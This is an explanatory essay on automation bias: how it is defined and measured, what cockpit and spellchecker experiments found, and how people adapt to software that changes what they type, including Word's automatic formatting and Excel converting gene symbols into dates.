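# Automation bias and adapting to software: how people defer to built-in assistants, and what this does to human agency

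## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. Much of the early research was on pilots using cockpit computers, and later studies found the same tendency among doctors using diagnostic or prescribing software. Most people now encounter the conditions for it at a desk, through built-in assistants. These are automated features, such as spelling checkers and AI writing tools, that come inside a program people already use and are usually switched on by default.

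Suppose a writer correctly types "the principal reason" in a letter, and her word processor's checker suggests "principle". She accepts the change. Two lines later she types "form" instead of "from". The checker doesn't flag it because "form" is a word, and she misses it too. She knows how to spell all four words and would have caught both mistakes on a careful reading. Accepting "principle" is a commission error, which means doing something wrong because the system advised it. Overlooking "form" is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

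Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in 1996, in the book chapter *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids*. They traced both errors to the same habit of using the automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and here people rely on whether the program has marked something instead of checking for themselves.

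This definition requires that the person had some way of noticing the error. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, ask whether someone with the expertise the role demands could have recognised the contrary evidence with proper effort. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction that his instruments visibly contradict meets that condition. If nothing in the cockpit contradicts the instruction, following it is a mistake but not automation bias. The same may be true of an error by an operator with an impossible workload. Policy writers often use the term more loosely. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply it to any over-reliance on an automated system. The narrower sense is more useful for working out what went wrong, because it separates people who could have noticed the error from those who could not.

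### Complacency, trust, aversion and accommodation

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. If the writer stops rereading her letters because the checker has worked well for a year, she has become complacent, even in a week when the checker makes no mistakes. Automation bias appears in a particular decision, when a person has an automated cue to follow and evidence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. The missed "form" could be an example of either.

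Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is something people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted risk-assessment software but preferred to use it because it lowered the professional risk of their decisions. Trust can also be justified. An accountant who accepts a spreadsheet's total for 4,000 rows is deferring to a machine that adds far better than she does, and checking the total herself would take days. In the rare case that the total is wrong, she has made an error, but not because she was biased.

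Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: a general reluctance to use automated advice, even when it is better than one's own judgement. A writer shows it when she turns off her spellchecker after one absurd correction, though it catches more of her typing errors than she does. Researchers have documented this pattern in people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake.

Accommodation is a change people make in their own behaviour so that software works. Someone who dictates messages may learn to pause between words and to avoid a colleague's surname that the program always gets wrong. She has changed how she speaks, even though she doesn't overestimate the program and her messages may contain no errors.

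### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias that can lead to a commission error. The bias is weak when a person never looks at the contrary evidence, and strong when they look at it and follow the software anyway. A writer who accepts "principle" at a glance shows weak bias. If she remembers that the adjective is "principal" but accepts the change because she assumes the program must be right, her bias is strong. In their view, weak bias resembles complacency and amounts to negligence where the stakes are high, while strong bias is a form of deference in which she treats the system's judgement as more credible than her own simply because it is the system's.

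Evidence for the weak kind is easy to find. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In simple cases, incorrect advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no decision support. One reason given for the commission errors was that students looked at less of the information that could have shown them the advice was wrong.

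The strong kind is harder to isolate. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka tried to distinguish failing to check the computer against other evidence from checking and then discounting that evidence. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated trouble in the other. In each of 18 trials, they read how often each source was correct, then chose which engine to shut down. The reliabilities varied across trials. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Individual students favored one source or the other, but as a group they followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in her simulator experiments came from a failure to check. That counts against strong bias, though the task was unusually easy because the students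 were given the error rates of both sources, which people rarely have at work.

Jovchevski and colleagues base their case for strong bias partly on *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assisted judgements, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times; 29 of these switches corrected an error and 38 introduced one. The 38 are supposed to be cases of strong bias, in which an expert overrides her own sound judgement, but weak bias, in which she glances at the AI's number and goes along with it, would produce the same results. The researchers included the two-week gap to limit learning from the first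 round, and an expert who no longer remembered her earlier estimate had no judgement of her own to override.

Klingbeil and colleagues' 2024 trust game provides better evidence. Players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, then received advice before choosing whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who thought the partner very likely to opt out, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect. Players made their judgement and received the contrary advice in the same round, so forgetting is not a plausible explanation.

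Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, however confident the person feels. This is a reply to the objection that people who lack confidence in their own answer, and who have seen the software do well, are rational to defer to it. In their example, a loan officer judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy, though without much confidence, but the scoring software rates the applicant high risk. He knows that its data contain too few people with that kind of income, and he defers to it anyway because it has usually been right.

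The loan officer does look biased, but mostly because he has a specific reason to doubt the software about this applicant. Without that reason, the objection still largely holds. A person who is right 60% of the time and follows an adviser who is right 80% of the time will sometimes give up a correct answer for a wrong one, but following the adviser is still the better policy. So a count of overturned correct answers is not enough to establish strong bias. Researchers would also have to show that people had grounds for discounting the advice in the cases where they took it.

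### Four outcomes and two rates

To measure automation bias, researchers usually look at whether people accept or reject advice and whether that advice is right, rather than at people's motives. Suppose the writer's checker makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and she accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | 76 (correct reliance) | 4 (under-reliance) | 80 |
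| Suggestion is wrong | 14 (over-reliance) | 6 (correct rejection) | 20 |

Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, so a user who accepts 14 of 20 wrong suggestions has an over-reliance rate of 70%. Under-reliance means rejecting the output when it is right, so if she also rejects 4 of 80 right suggestions, her under-reliance rate is 5%. If she corrects all six of the wrong suggestions she rejects, and replaces the four right ones with wrong answers, she ends up with 76 + 6 = 82 right answers, two more than the software alone. This small gain depends on how many wrong suggestions she corrects. If she corrects only three of the six, she ends up with 79 right answers, one fewer than if she had accepted everything.

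Almost none of this can be seen from her overall acceptance rate of 90%. Another user might also accept 90 suggestions, all 80 right ones and 10 wrong ones, and on the same assumption finish with 90 right answers. A third might accept 70 right ones and all 20 wrong ones and finish with 70. This is why Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments, left out studies that measured only agreement with the AI or switching towards it. The aim is to measure whether people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference.

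The rate of automation bias also depends on the denominator. The writer's 14 errors are 70% of the wrong suggestions but only 14% of all suggestions. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 of all 560 assisted judgements. Those 560 include cases where the AI was right, so following it could not have caused an error. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, so the 7% should not be compared with the writer's 70%.

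### What would the person have answered alone?

The table lists 14 wrong answers that the writer accepted, but she might have made some of those mistakes without the checker. If she would have made nine of them anyway, the checker caused only five.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) deals with this by recording the first answer, the advice and the final answer. A person who starts right has over-relied if they switch to wrong advice, and shows correct self-reliance if they keep their answer. A person who starts wrong shows correct reliance on the AI by switching to right advice, and incorrect self-reliance by refusing it. When the first answer and the advice agree, researchers cannot infer reliance. This definition of over-reliance is stricter than the one in the table. If the writer would have been right unaided on the five suggestions that misled her and the six she rejected, her strict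 over-reliance rate is 5 out of 11, or about 45%, compared with 70% under the looser count.

Unaided answers also show how well a person does without the software. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares joint performance with that of the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the information in both. The writer got 82 answers right with the checker on, two more than the software alone, but if she would have got 85 right with it off, she did worse by using it.

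Most experimenters ask people for their unaided answer before showing them the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence and 4 presented the advice alongside the task (some did both). But answering first makes people think, which is a known way to reduce over-reliance. A writer who sees a suggestion mid-sentence has no chance to answer first, so results from these experiments may understate over-reliance in ordinary use.

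Researchers can instead compare how people with and without the aid handle the same events. In Skitka's study, an automated monitor failed to announce six events. Participants with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. This method works for omission errors, which the four-outcome table leaves out because the software offered nothing to accept or reject, but it cannot show which individual misses the software caused. Rosbach and colleagues recorded each person's first answer two weeks before that person judged the same images with the AI. However, people sometimes change their minds about difficult images without any AI advice, and no group judged the images twice without the AI, so some of the 38 harmful switches might have happened anyway.

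For numerical answers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If an expert first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. The formula does not work when the first answer equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always falls between 0 and 1 and found an average of 0.51, compared with roughly 0.3 in earlier research on advice-taking in general. A high weight is not in itself a fault, because moving halfway towards the answer of an independent and well-meaning adviser is often sensible. The weight does not measure whether the advice was good.

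### Advice in free text

All of these measures work best when the software gives one answer that is either right or wrong. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI writing tools, produces paragraphs that can mix true and false statements, so the same behaviour can get different scores depending on what is counted. Suppose it drafts a letter with ten factual statements, two of them false, and the writer deletes one false statement and keeps the rest. If each statement is scored separately, she accepted one of the two false ones, an over-reliance rate of 50%. If the letter is scored as a whole, she accepted a flawed draft, and the rate is 100%. A grader who passes any draft that is mostly right would record no over-reliance.

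*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes further problems with measurement. A model asked to choose between two options may argue for both, and a user may be persuaded by its argument but still reject its recommendation. People also go back and forth with a chatbot, refining their questions, so no clear point separates the user's unaided answer from the model's advice. By the end of the exchange, the model may have shaped how the user frames the problem, which a score based on whether the user accepts or rejects the advice would miss.

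Personal and moral questions may have no correct answer to score against, but AI advice can still sway people on them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced moral judgements even when the advice was inconsistent, and other work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people less critical of its reasoning.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose counting how much of the output a user adopts, in words or suggestions, and tracking behaviour such as clicks on sources and follow-up questions. These measures are practical, but the amount adopted doesn't measure quality, and a click on a source is only a rough sign that someone checked it. They also want researchers to judge reliance by its results, with over-reliance defined as relying on the model and not getting the outcome one wanted. This avoids the need for a single correct output, but it makes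 the score depend partly on luck. Someone who takes careless medical advice and recovers anyway would count as having relied appropriately. Someone who checks good career advice, follows it and still doesn't get the job would count as over-reliant.

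## What did the first experiments find in cockpits and word processors?

In the late 1990s, researchers studied automation bias by having people use a flight simulator with a computerised aid that was usually right, and recording what they did when it was wrong. A few years later, a team in Pittsburgh ran a similar experiment with a business letter and the checker in Microsoft Word. In both settings, people followed wrong advice (commission errors) and missed problems the software hadn't flagged (omission errors), though many of them knew enough to avoid both.

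### Students in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published their simulator experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), it was the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help.

Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each on a desktop computer. They had three jobs to do at once. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target. They followed the aircraft across a map and pressed a button whenever it passed a waypoint, as if radioing in their position. They also watched a set of gauges and pressed a button when one entered its red zone. If a student did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student could easily miss an event without knowing.

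Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but could make mistakes, whereas the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events in a session, the aid handled 88 correctly. It failed to announce six, and on another six it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map on the same screen.

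Based on the averages given earlier, students with the aid missed 41% of the events, and those without it missed 3%. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. In her NASA write-up of the experiment, Skitka reports that nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. The aided students didn't think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

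The comparison of missed events is the stronger of the two results, because both groups faced the same six events. Nobody in the unaided group received an instruction, so the 65% has no baseline, and some of those button presses may have been slips unrelated to the aid. Skitka's team counted any response as noticing an event, even pressing the wrong button. That lenient rule may partly explain why the unaided students missed only 3% of these six events but responded correctly to only about four in five of the 88 routine ones. The rule was the same for both groups, though, so it can't explain the gap between 3% and 41%.

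Overall, the students with the aid did better, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it. With the aid, students gained about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. That is a good trade if every event matters equally, but it might not be in a real aircraft, where one missed warning can do more harm than a dozen late radio calls. The aid also did not seem to free the students' attention for anything else, since their joystick tracking was no better than the other group's and they found the session just as difficult.

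Twelve failures in 67 minutes is far more than anyone would tolerate in a working aircraft, and this could bias the results in either direction. Frequent failures gave the students plenty of reason to start checking, but most still followed wrong instructions. A pilot whose equipment hasn't failed in a year has less reason to check, and might do worse. But pilots have far more training than these students, who had two five-minute practice flights.

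Skitka's team tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. They compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, using the same simulator and an aid that again made six errors of each kind. The pairs did not do significantly better on either kind. This was a somewhat weak test, because the "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Some of the students, alone or in pairs, were told to verify every instruction from the aid, and some saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Teaching students about omission and commission errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but it had no effect on the number of events they missed.

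### Pilots and a false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who were used to "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace many of the traditional dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed the alerting system to announce an engine fire when there was none. Before the flight, they had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that could confirm a fire.

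Almost all the pilots shut down an engine in response to the false message. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

When the pilots had time to think about it on the questionnaire, they rejected the policy of shutting down an engine as soon as a fire warning appeared. This weakens the defence that they acted sensibly because an unnecessary shutdown is less dangerous than an engine fire. We can't tell from their answers how much of the gap between what they said and what they did came from trust in the computer and how much from the pressure of a possible emergency, since a pilot facing a fire warning has only seconds to decide and the questionnaire had no such time pressure.

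Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been present. A pilot who believes that an engine was on fire may sincerely recall a second sign of it. An investigator who relied on interviews could therefore conclude that a crew had confirmed the warning when no confirming evidence existed. The investigator also couldn't distinguish a pilot who never looked at the other indicators from one who looked and misread them.

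Every pilot received the same false message, so the fire scenario can't show how many would have shut down an engine without it. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that compared two kinds of equipment. In that study, 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with automatic sensing. The difference is consistent with automation changing what trained crews did, though the percentages alone don't establish that each shutdown was a mistake. Mosier and colleagues also made pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect.

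### A business letter in Word 2003

Both cockpit studies gave people several tasks at once. Many researchers who study how people work with machines believed that automation bias arises only when people divide their attention in this way. Editing a letter is a single task, so it is a useful test of that belief.

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues published such a test in 2005. They recruited 65 students, about half undergraduates and half graduates, and obtained their verbal scores on standardised admissions tests from university records. They classed students who scored above the median as strong writers and those below it as weaker, though only relative to the group, since all of them had got into a major university.

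Each student edited the same business letter in Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker, which marks suspected problems with wavy lines, was on for 37 students and off for 28. The researchers had planted 15 items in the letter, five of each kind:

- **Flagged errors** were real mistakes that the checker marked.
- **False alarms** were correct passages that the checker marked as mistakes. CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness*, an early report on the research, gives an example from a passage recommending a Michael Bales for a job. The letter correctly read "Bales has", but the checker treated "Bales" as a plural and suggested "have".
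- **Unflagged errors** were real mistakes that the checker missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out" or "similar rolls" for "similar roles".

Galletta's team then counted how many items of each kind were wrong in the finished letter. Leaving "rolls" alone counted as an error, and so did changing "Bales has" to "Bales have".

With the checker off, weaker writers left far more of the errors it would have flagged than strong writers did. With it on, both groups left fewer, and the difference between them disappeared.

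The researchers had expected false alarms to fool only the weaker writers. With the checker off, the two groups did about equally well on these passages. With it on, both did much worse, accepting bad suggestions and spoiling correct text. The strong writers' verbal ability gave them no significant protection.

With the checker off, strong writers missed far fewer of the unflagged errors than weaker writers did. Strong writers who had it on left about twice as many of these errors in the letter as those who had it off, and did no better than the weaker writers. The weaker writers also did worse with the checker on, though by less. Galletta's team had expected the weaker writers' performance to drop more, because they would be more likely to trust unmarked text.

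Changing "Bales has" to "Bales have" because of a wavy line is a commission error, like pressing a button because the monitoring aid prompted it. Overlooking "rolls" because it has no wavy line is an omission error, like missing a gauge reading that the aid didn't flag. The letter experiment measures commission errors better than the cockpit experiment did, because students without the checker could also spoil the five correct passages, so their results show how often people make bad changes on their own. Students with the checker made significantly more of these changes.

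It is also good evidence of automation bias in the narrow sense. Strong writers without the checker caught many of the unflagged errors, so those with it could presumably have caught them too.

A false alarm can also lead to further changes that hide the original mistake. Galletta and his colleagues give the example "Multiple regression was run", which refers to a single statistical analysis. The checker underlined "regression" and suggested "regressions". If the writer accepted, the checker then underlined "was" and suggested "were". The result, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical and has no wavy lines left, but it now means that several analyses were run.

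The researchers changed one setting in the software, and that was enough to make capable writers edit worse. This doesn't really support the clean division in Galletta's comment to CBS News: "It's not a software problem, it's a behavior problem." The writers' behaviour was certainly part of the problem, but the checker's presence brought it about.

### How far do the letter results generalise?

The 65 students were divided by ability and by whether the checker was on, so the groups averaged about 16 students, and each student saw only five items of each kind. The large differences are fairly convincing, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest advantage for strong writers on false alarms. All the items also came from a single letter, and five different false alarms, some more obviously absurd, might have fooled fewer people.

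The researchers also chose how often the checker would be wrong. It was right about only five of the 15 planted items, whereas the cockpit aid was right about 88 of 100 events. The letter experiment is therefore a poor guide to whether someone should leave the checker on. A hurried email with a dozen ordinary typing errors and one false alarm would probably end up with fewer errors with the checker on, even if the writer accepted the false correction. Unflagged errors were not rare in practice, though, at least in grammar. When Kies tested Word 2003 on the 20 most common grammatical errors, it detected six and gave incorrect suggestions for two of those.

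Some reported figures come from an earlier stage of the research. CBS News covered only the 33 undergraduates and gave averages of up to 17 errors per letter. The published experiment planted only 15 items, so the errors in the press figures must have been counted differently, and those figures shouldn't be combined with the later results.

Students editing a letter for a researcher may also care less about it than people care about their own work, though these undergraduates believed their course credit depended on how well they did. Someone editing her own letter knows what she meant to say, which could make a bad suggestion easier to reject. It could also make an unflagged error harder to see, because she may read what she intended instead of what is on the page. These findings also come from Word 2003, which followed fixed rules and marked isolated words and phrases. An AI assistant that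 rewrites whole paragraphs fails in different ways, which researchers would need to study separately.

Professional editing doesn't always catch this kind of mistake. In October 2005, the *New York Times* reviewed the first episode of the comedian Stephen Colbert's programme, in which he popularised the word "truthiness", but printed the word as "trustiness". Oxford University Press (2007) pointed out that this was the first replacement Microsoft Word suggested for "truthiness", which was not in its dictionary. Someone probably accepted the suggestion, but we can't tell from the printed review who did or whether they stopped to think.

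## How do people cope with software that changes what they type?

The checker in Galletta's experiment marked words and left the writer to accept or ignore its suggestions. Word, like many other programs, also has features that change text automatically. They turn "teh" into "the", straight quotation marks into curly ones, and a line that begins with "1." into a numbered list. Often this is what the writer wanted. When it isn't, she has to notice the change, undo it and work out how to stop it happening again. She may find it easier to change how she types.

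### Modes and mode errors

Designers were arguing about modes, a version of this problem, before word processors had automatic formatting. A mode is a program state that changes what a keystroke does. Caps Lock is a familiar example, and computing courses often use vi, a text editor from the 1970s. The University of Alberta's *Human Error* lecture slides show that pressing l in vi moves the cursor one place to the right in command mode but types an l in insert mode. The user presses i to enter insert mode and Escape to return to command mode.

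A mode error happens when someone presses the right key for one mode while the program is in another. Suppose a vi user wants to add "hill" and believes she is in insert mode, but she is still in command mode. The h moves the cursor one place to the left and the i switches to insert mode, so only "ll" goes into the text, in slightly the wrong place. In Bravo, an editor that researchers at Xerox built in the 1970s, the results could be much worse. Typing "edit" in its command mode would select everything (e), delete it (d) and insert (i) the letter t.

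*Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, defines slips as cases where the user's intention was proper but the result did not match it. Norman counted mode errors as slips. The vi user can spell "hill" and knows how both modes work. She is wrong only about which mode she is in, so more lessons in vi might not help her. Norman's main remedy was feedback. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* lists his rule that designers should make the state of the system clearly available to the user.

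Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox, preferred to get rid of modes. In the mid-1970s he and Tim Mott built an editor called Gypsy, in which typing always put text at the cursor. To delete or move a passage, the user selected it and then chose a command, so the editor didn't need a separate state for commands. Most later word processors work in much the same way.

Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, doubted that mode indicators were enough, because writers focus on their sentences and don't look at the part of the screen or keyboard that shows the mode. Many keyboards have a Caps Lock light, and people still type half a line in capitals before they notice. In *The Humane Interface* (2000), Raskin therefore defined an interface as modal for a given action if the action's result depends on the current state and the user isn't attending to that state. He made an exception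 for states that people physically hold in place, such as by keeping a finger on Shift, because the effort reminds them of the state.

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton tested both ideas in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (1992). People edited text and switched between modes with either the keyboard or a foot pedal, with or without a visual signal of the current mode. The visual signal reduced mode errors, as Norman would have expected, but the pedal reduced them more. In a second experiment, a pedal that people had to keep pressed worked better than one that stayed down by itself. That supports Raskin's exception, though few people would want to use a foot pedal for everyday writing.

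### Lists that start themselves

Automatic formatting can put a writer into a mode she never asked for and may not know exists, whereas a vi user enters insert mode by pressing a key for that purpose.

Suppose she is typing meeting minutes and starts a line with "1. Budget". With Word's usual settings, the line becomes the first item of a numbered list. It looks the same apart from a small indent, but several keys now work differently. Return starts a line with "2." instead of a plain one, and Tab moves the item to a lower level of the list. If she pressed Return wanting an ordinary paragraph next, she has made a mode error, and the only feedback she had beforehand was the indent.

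She can undo or avoid the automatic list in several ways. Pressing Ctrl+Z straight away reverses the formatting and keeps the text she typed, and pressing Return again on the empty item ends the list. She can also turn the feature off, if she can find the setting, or write "Item 1" instead of "1." so that the list never appears. The minutes are still readable with this last solution, but it is an accommodation because she chooses her wording to suit the software.

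*User Recalled Occurrences of Usability Errors* (Mentis and Gay, 2003) gives some idea of how much software that changes what people type bothered them. In an online questionnaire, 67 people described 383 frustrating incidents with browsers, text editors, email programs and other technology. The researchers picked two incidents at random from each person, so that everyone counted equally, and sorted these 134 by the stage at which things went wrong. Ninety-one were classed as Outcome, which covers what the system does in response to a user's action. Of those 91, 16 (17.6%) involved automatic formatting, mostly in Word, compared with 35 for bugs and 17 for internet pop-ups.

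Automatic formatting, though meant as a convenience, accounted for about 12% of all 134 incidents, almost as many as pop-ups. People reported these incidents from memory, and they may remember interruptions better than other problems. Earlier research using the same categories had found that most usability errors arose at another stage, when people were working out which action would do what they wanted. The questionnaire is therefore better evidence of what annoyed people than of what delayed them most.

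Virginia Postrel had described the same annoyance five years earlier in *Feature Creature* (Forbes ASAP, 1998). She thought Word drove people mad because it acted on assumptions about what they wanted, not because of the animated paper clip that other columnists blamed. Her example was a writer who types "A." and finds that the program has turned her document into an outline. She pointed out that a telephone did not guess the rest of a half-dialled number, and a car did not rearrange its pedals.

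Postrel accepted that the features might be wonderful for people who already understood Word, but wrote that they looked like bugs to everyone else. This fits the idea of a mode quite well, since whether the behaviour is predictable or baffling depends on whether the user knows what state the program is in. Her column is one person's testimony, and she was partly using Word to attack over-detailed government regulation, but users in Mentis and Gay's questionnaire made much the same complaint.

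### How Excel turned genes into dates

Postrel's writer lost some time and her temper. In genetics, the same kind of feature damaged published data.

Geneticists refer to genes by short symbols. The gene for a protein called septin 2 had the symbol SEPT2, and another gene had the symbol MARCH1. When someone typed SEPT2 into Microsoft Excel, or used Excel to open a text file that contained it, Excel treated it as 2 September and displayed "2-Sep". Excel also replaced the symbol stored in the cell with a number, because it stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900. If the conversion happened in 2025, a researcher who noticed the date and changed the cell's format back to text got "45902" instead of SEPT2.

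Excel turned other labels into numbers. It changed the identifier 2310009E13, which refers to a piece of mouse DNA, to 2.31E+19, because it treats digits on either side of an E as scientific notation.

Zeeberg and colleagues warned biologists about both problems in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004), after noticing that gene names in their own data had changed. For *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta wrote software to search the Excel files published alongside papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. About one in five of the papers with gene lists in these files (704 of 3,597) had at least one converted name.

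Many scientists heard about this result, and Ziemann's group wanted to know whether it had made them more careful. In *Gene name errors: Lessons not learned* (2021), Abeysooriya and colleagues searched papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117, or 30.9%. Their new software also caught five-digit numbers such as 45902, which the earlier search had missed, so the rise from 20% to 31% doesn't mean that scientists had become more careless. Within the newer data, though, errors accumulated no more slowly after 2016.

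A paper's conclusions can be right even if its list is damaged, because the authors may have finished their analysis in other software before they opened the list in Excel. The damage mainly harms the next researcher, who searches the list for SEPT2 and concludes that it isn't there.

These mistakes resemble omission errors. A date in a column of genes is easy to recognise, so the authors could have caught it, but a list can run to thousands of rows and Excel gave no warning that it had changed two of them. Checking the list took a lot of time and effort relative to the chance of finding an error. Reviewers and editors evidently let the files through as well.

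Microsoft Excel misreads some gene names as dates. In 2020, the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves the names of human genes, published new guidelines that took this problem into account. SEPT2 became SEPTIN2, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. James Vincent reported in The Verge that the committee had renamed 27 genes over about a year (*Scientists rename human genes to stop Microsoft Excel from misreading them as dates*, 2020).

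In October 2023, Microsoft announced a setting that lets people stop Excel from turning combinations of letters and numbers into dates. The conversion is on by default.

Biologists spent 19 years adapting to Excel, from Zeeberg's warning to Microsoft's new setting. They formatted columns as text before pasting in data, wrote software to detect the errors and eventually changed the names of genes. The renaming was probably sensible, since a committee could do once what thousands of researchers had failed to do file by file. But decades of papers use the old symbols, so anyone searching the literature on SEPTIN2 has to know about SEPT2 too. Renaming also couldn't repair files already published, or protect every symbol in every language. For example, AGO2, which is safe in English, looks like a date in Spanish because "ago" is short for August.

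Microsoft had a reasonable case for converting entries to dates by default. Far more people use Excel for dates than for genes, and most of those who type something like "Sept 2" want a date. But that doesn't explain why biologists had to wait until 2023 for a way to turn the conversion off, since an off switch would have taken nothing away from the people who wanted dates.

### What autocorrection gives back

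People remember the autocorrection that ruined a message, but are less likely to notice the hundreds that fixed typing errors. Suppose a phone corrects 20 slips in an afternoon, saving two seconds each time, and wrongly changes one surname, which takes ten seconds to fix. Its owner may remember only the surname, even though autocorrection saved 30 seconds overall.

For *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (2019), Palin, Feit and colleagues recorded 37,370 volunteers copying sentences on their phones in an online typing test. On average, the volunteers typed 36.2 words a minute and left uncorrected mistakes amounting to 2.3% of the text's length. Those who used autocorrection tended to type faster, while those who used word prediction, which offers a row of words to tap, tended to type more slowly.

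The volunteers chose their own settings, so these correlations don't establish that autocorrection made anyone faster. Quick typists may be more willing to leave it on because they can be careless about individual letters, and slow typists may turn to predictions because they find typing hard. The task also suited autocorrection, because copied sentences contain fewer nicknames and private jokes than messages to friends.

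In *A Cost-Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016), Quinn and Zhai varied how readily a phone keyboard offered word suggestions, from never to always. With more suggestions, people tapped less but took longer on average, because they had to read each suggestion and decide whether to use it. They still preferred more suggestions. A company that followed its customers' preferences would therefore keep the suggestions on, even if they slowed people down.

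Autocorrection takes less attention than a suggestion bar because the typist doesn't have to choose anything, which also means she is never prompted to reject its mistakes and can easily miss them. A suggestion bar leaves the decision to her, but she spends time on every word she considers. Which is better depends on how often the software is right and how much a missed error matters. Automatic correction clearly makes sense for "teh" in a text message, but not for a column of gene symbols.

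### Why do people leave the settings alone?

A person who dislikes automatic formatting can turn it off. According to Mentis and Gay, this would have dealt with almost all of the formatting incidents that people reported to them. Three participants said they knew the formatting could be turned off but didn't know how.

Wendy Mackay studied how people customise software more generally in *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software* (1991). She followed 51 users of Project Athena, a network of 1,100 workstations at MIT, through interviews, questionnaires and automatic records of changes to their settings. Nearly two-thirds named lack of time as a barrier, and a third said they did not know how to customise their software. "Time spent customizing", as she put it, "is time spent not working." People made the software good enough and went back to their jobs. She discusses the research in *Computer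 in the Loop*, a recent interview.

This is often a reasonable choice. If an unwanted list wastes ten seconds of someone's time twice a week, she loses about 17 minutes a year. She would need nearly two years to recover half an hour spent exploring menus, and she can't know in advance whether she will find the right option. But if 500 employees each lose 17 minutes a year, their organisation loses more than 140 hours, and one person who finds the setting could save most of that time.

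Mackay found that groups tend to have what she calls a local guru, a colleague who becomes the unofficial expert on Word or some other important program. Others solve problems by asking this person, who learns more as a result. When a reorganisation left one group without its expert, somebody else grew into the role. Settings spread from such people to their colleagues, so someone working alone at home may have the hardest time changing an unwanted default.

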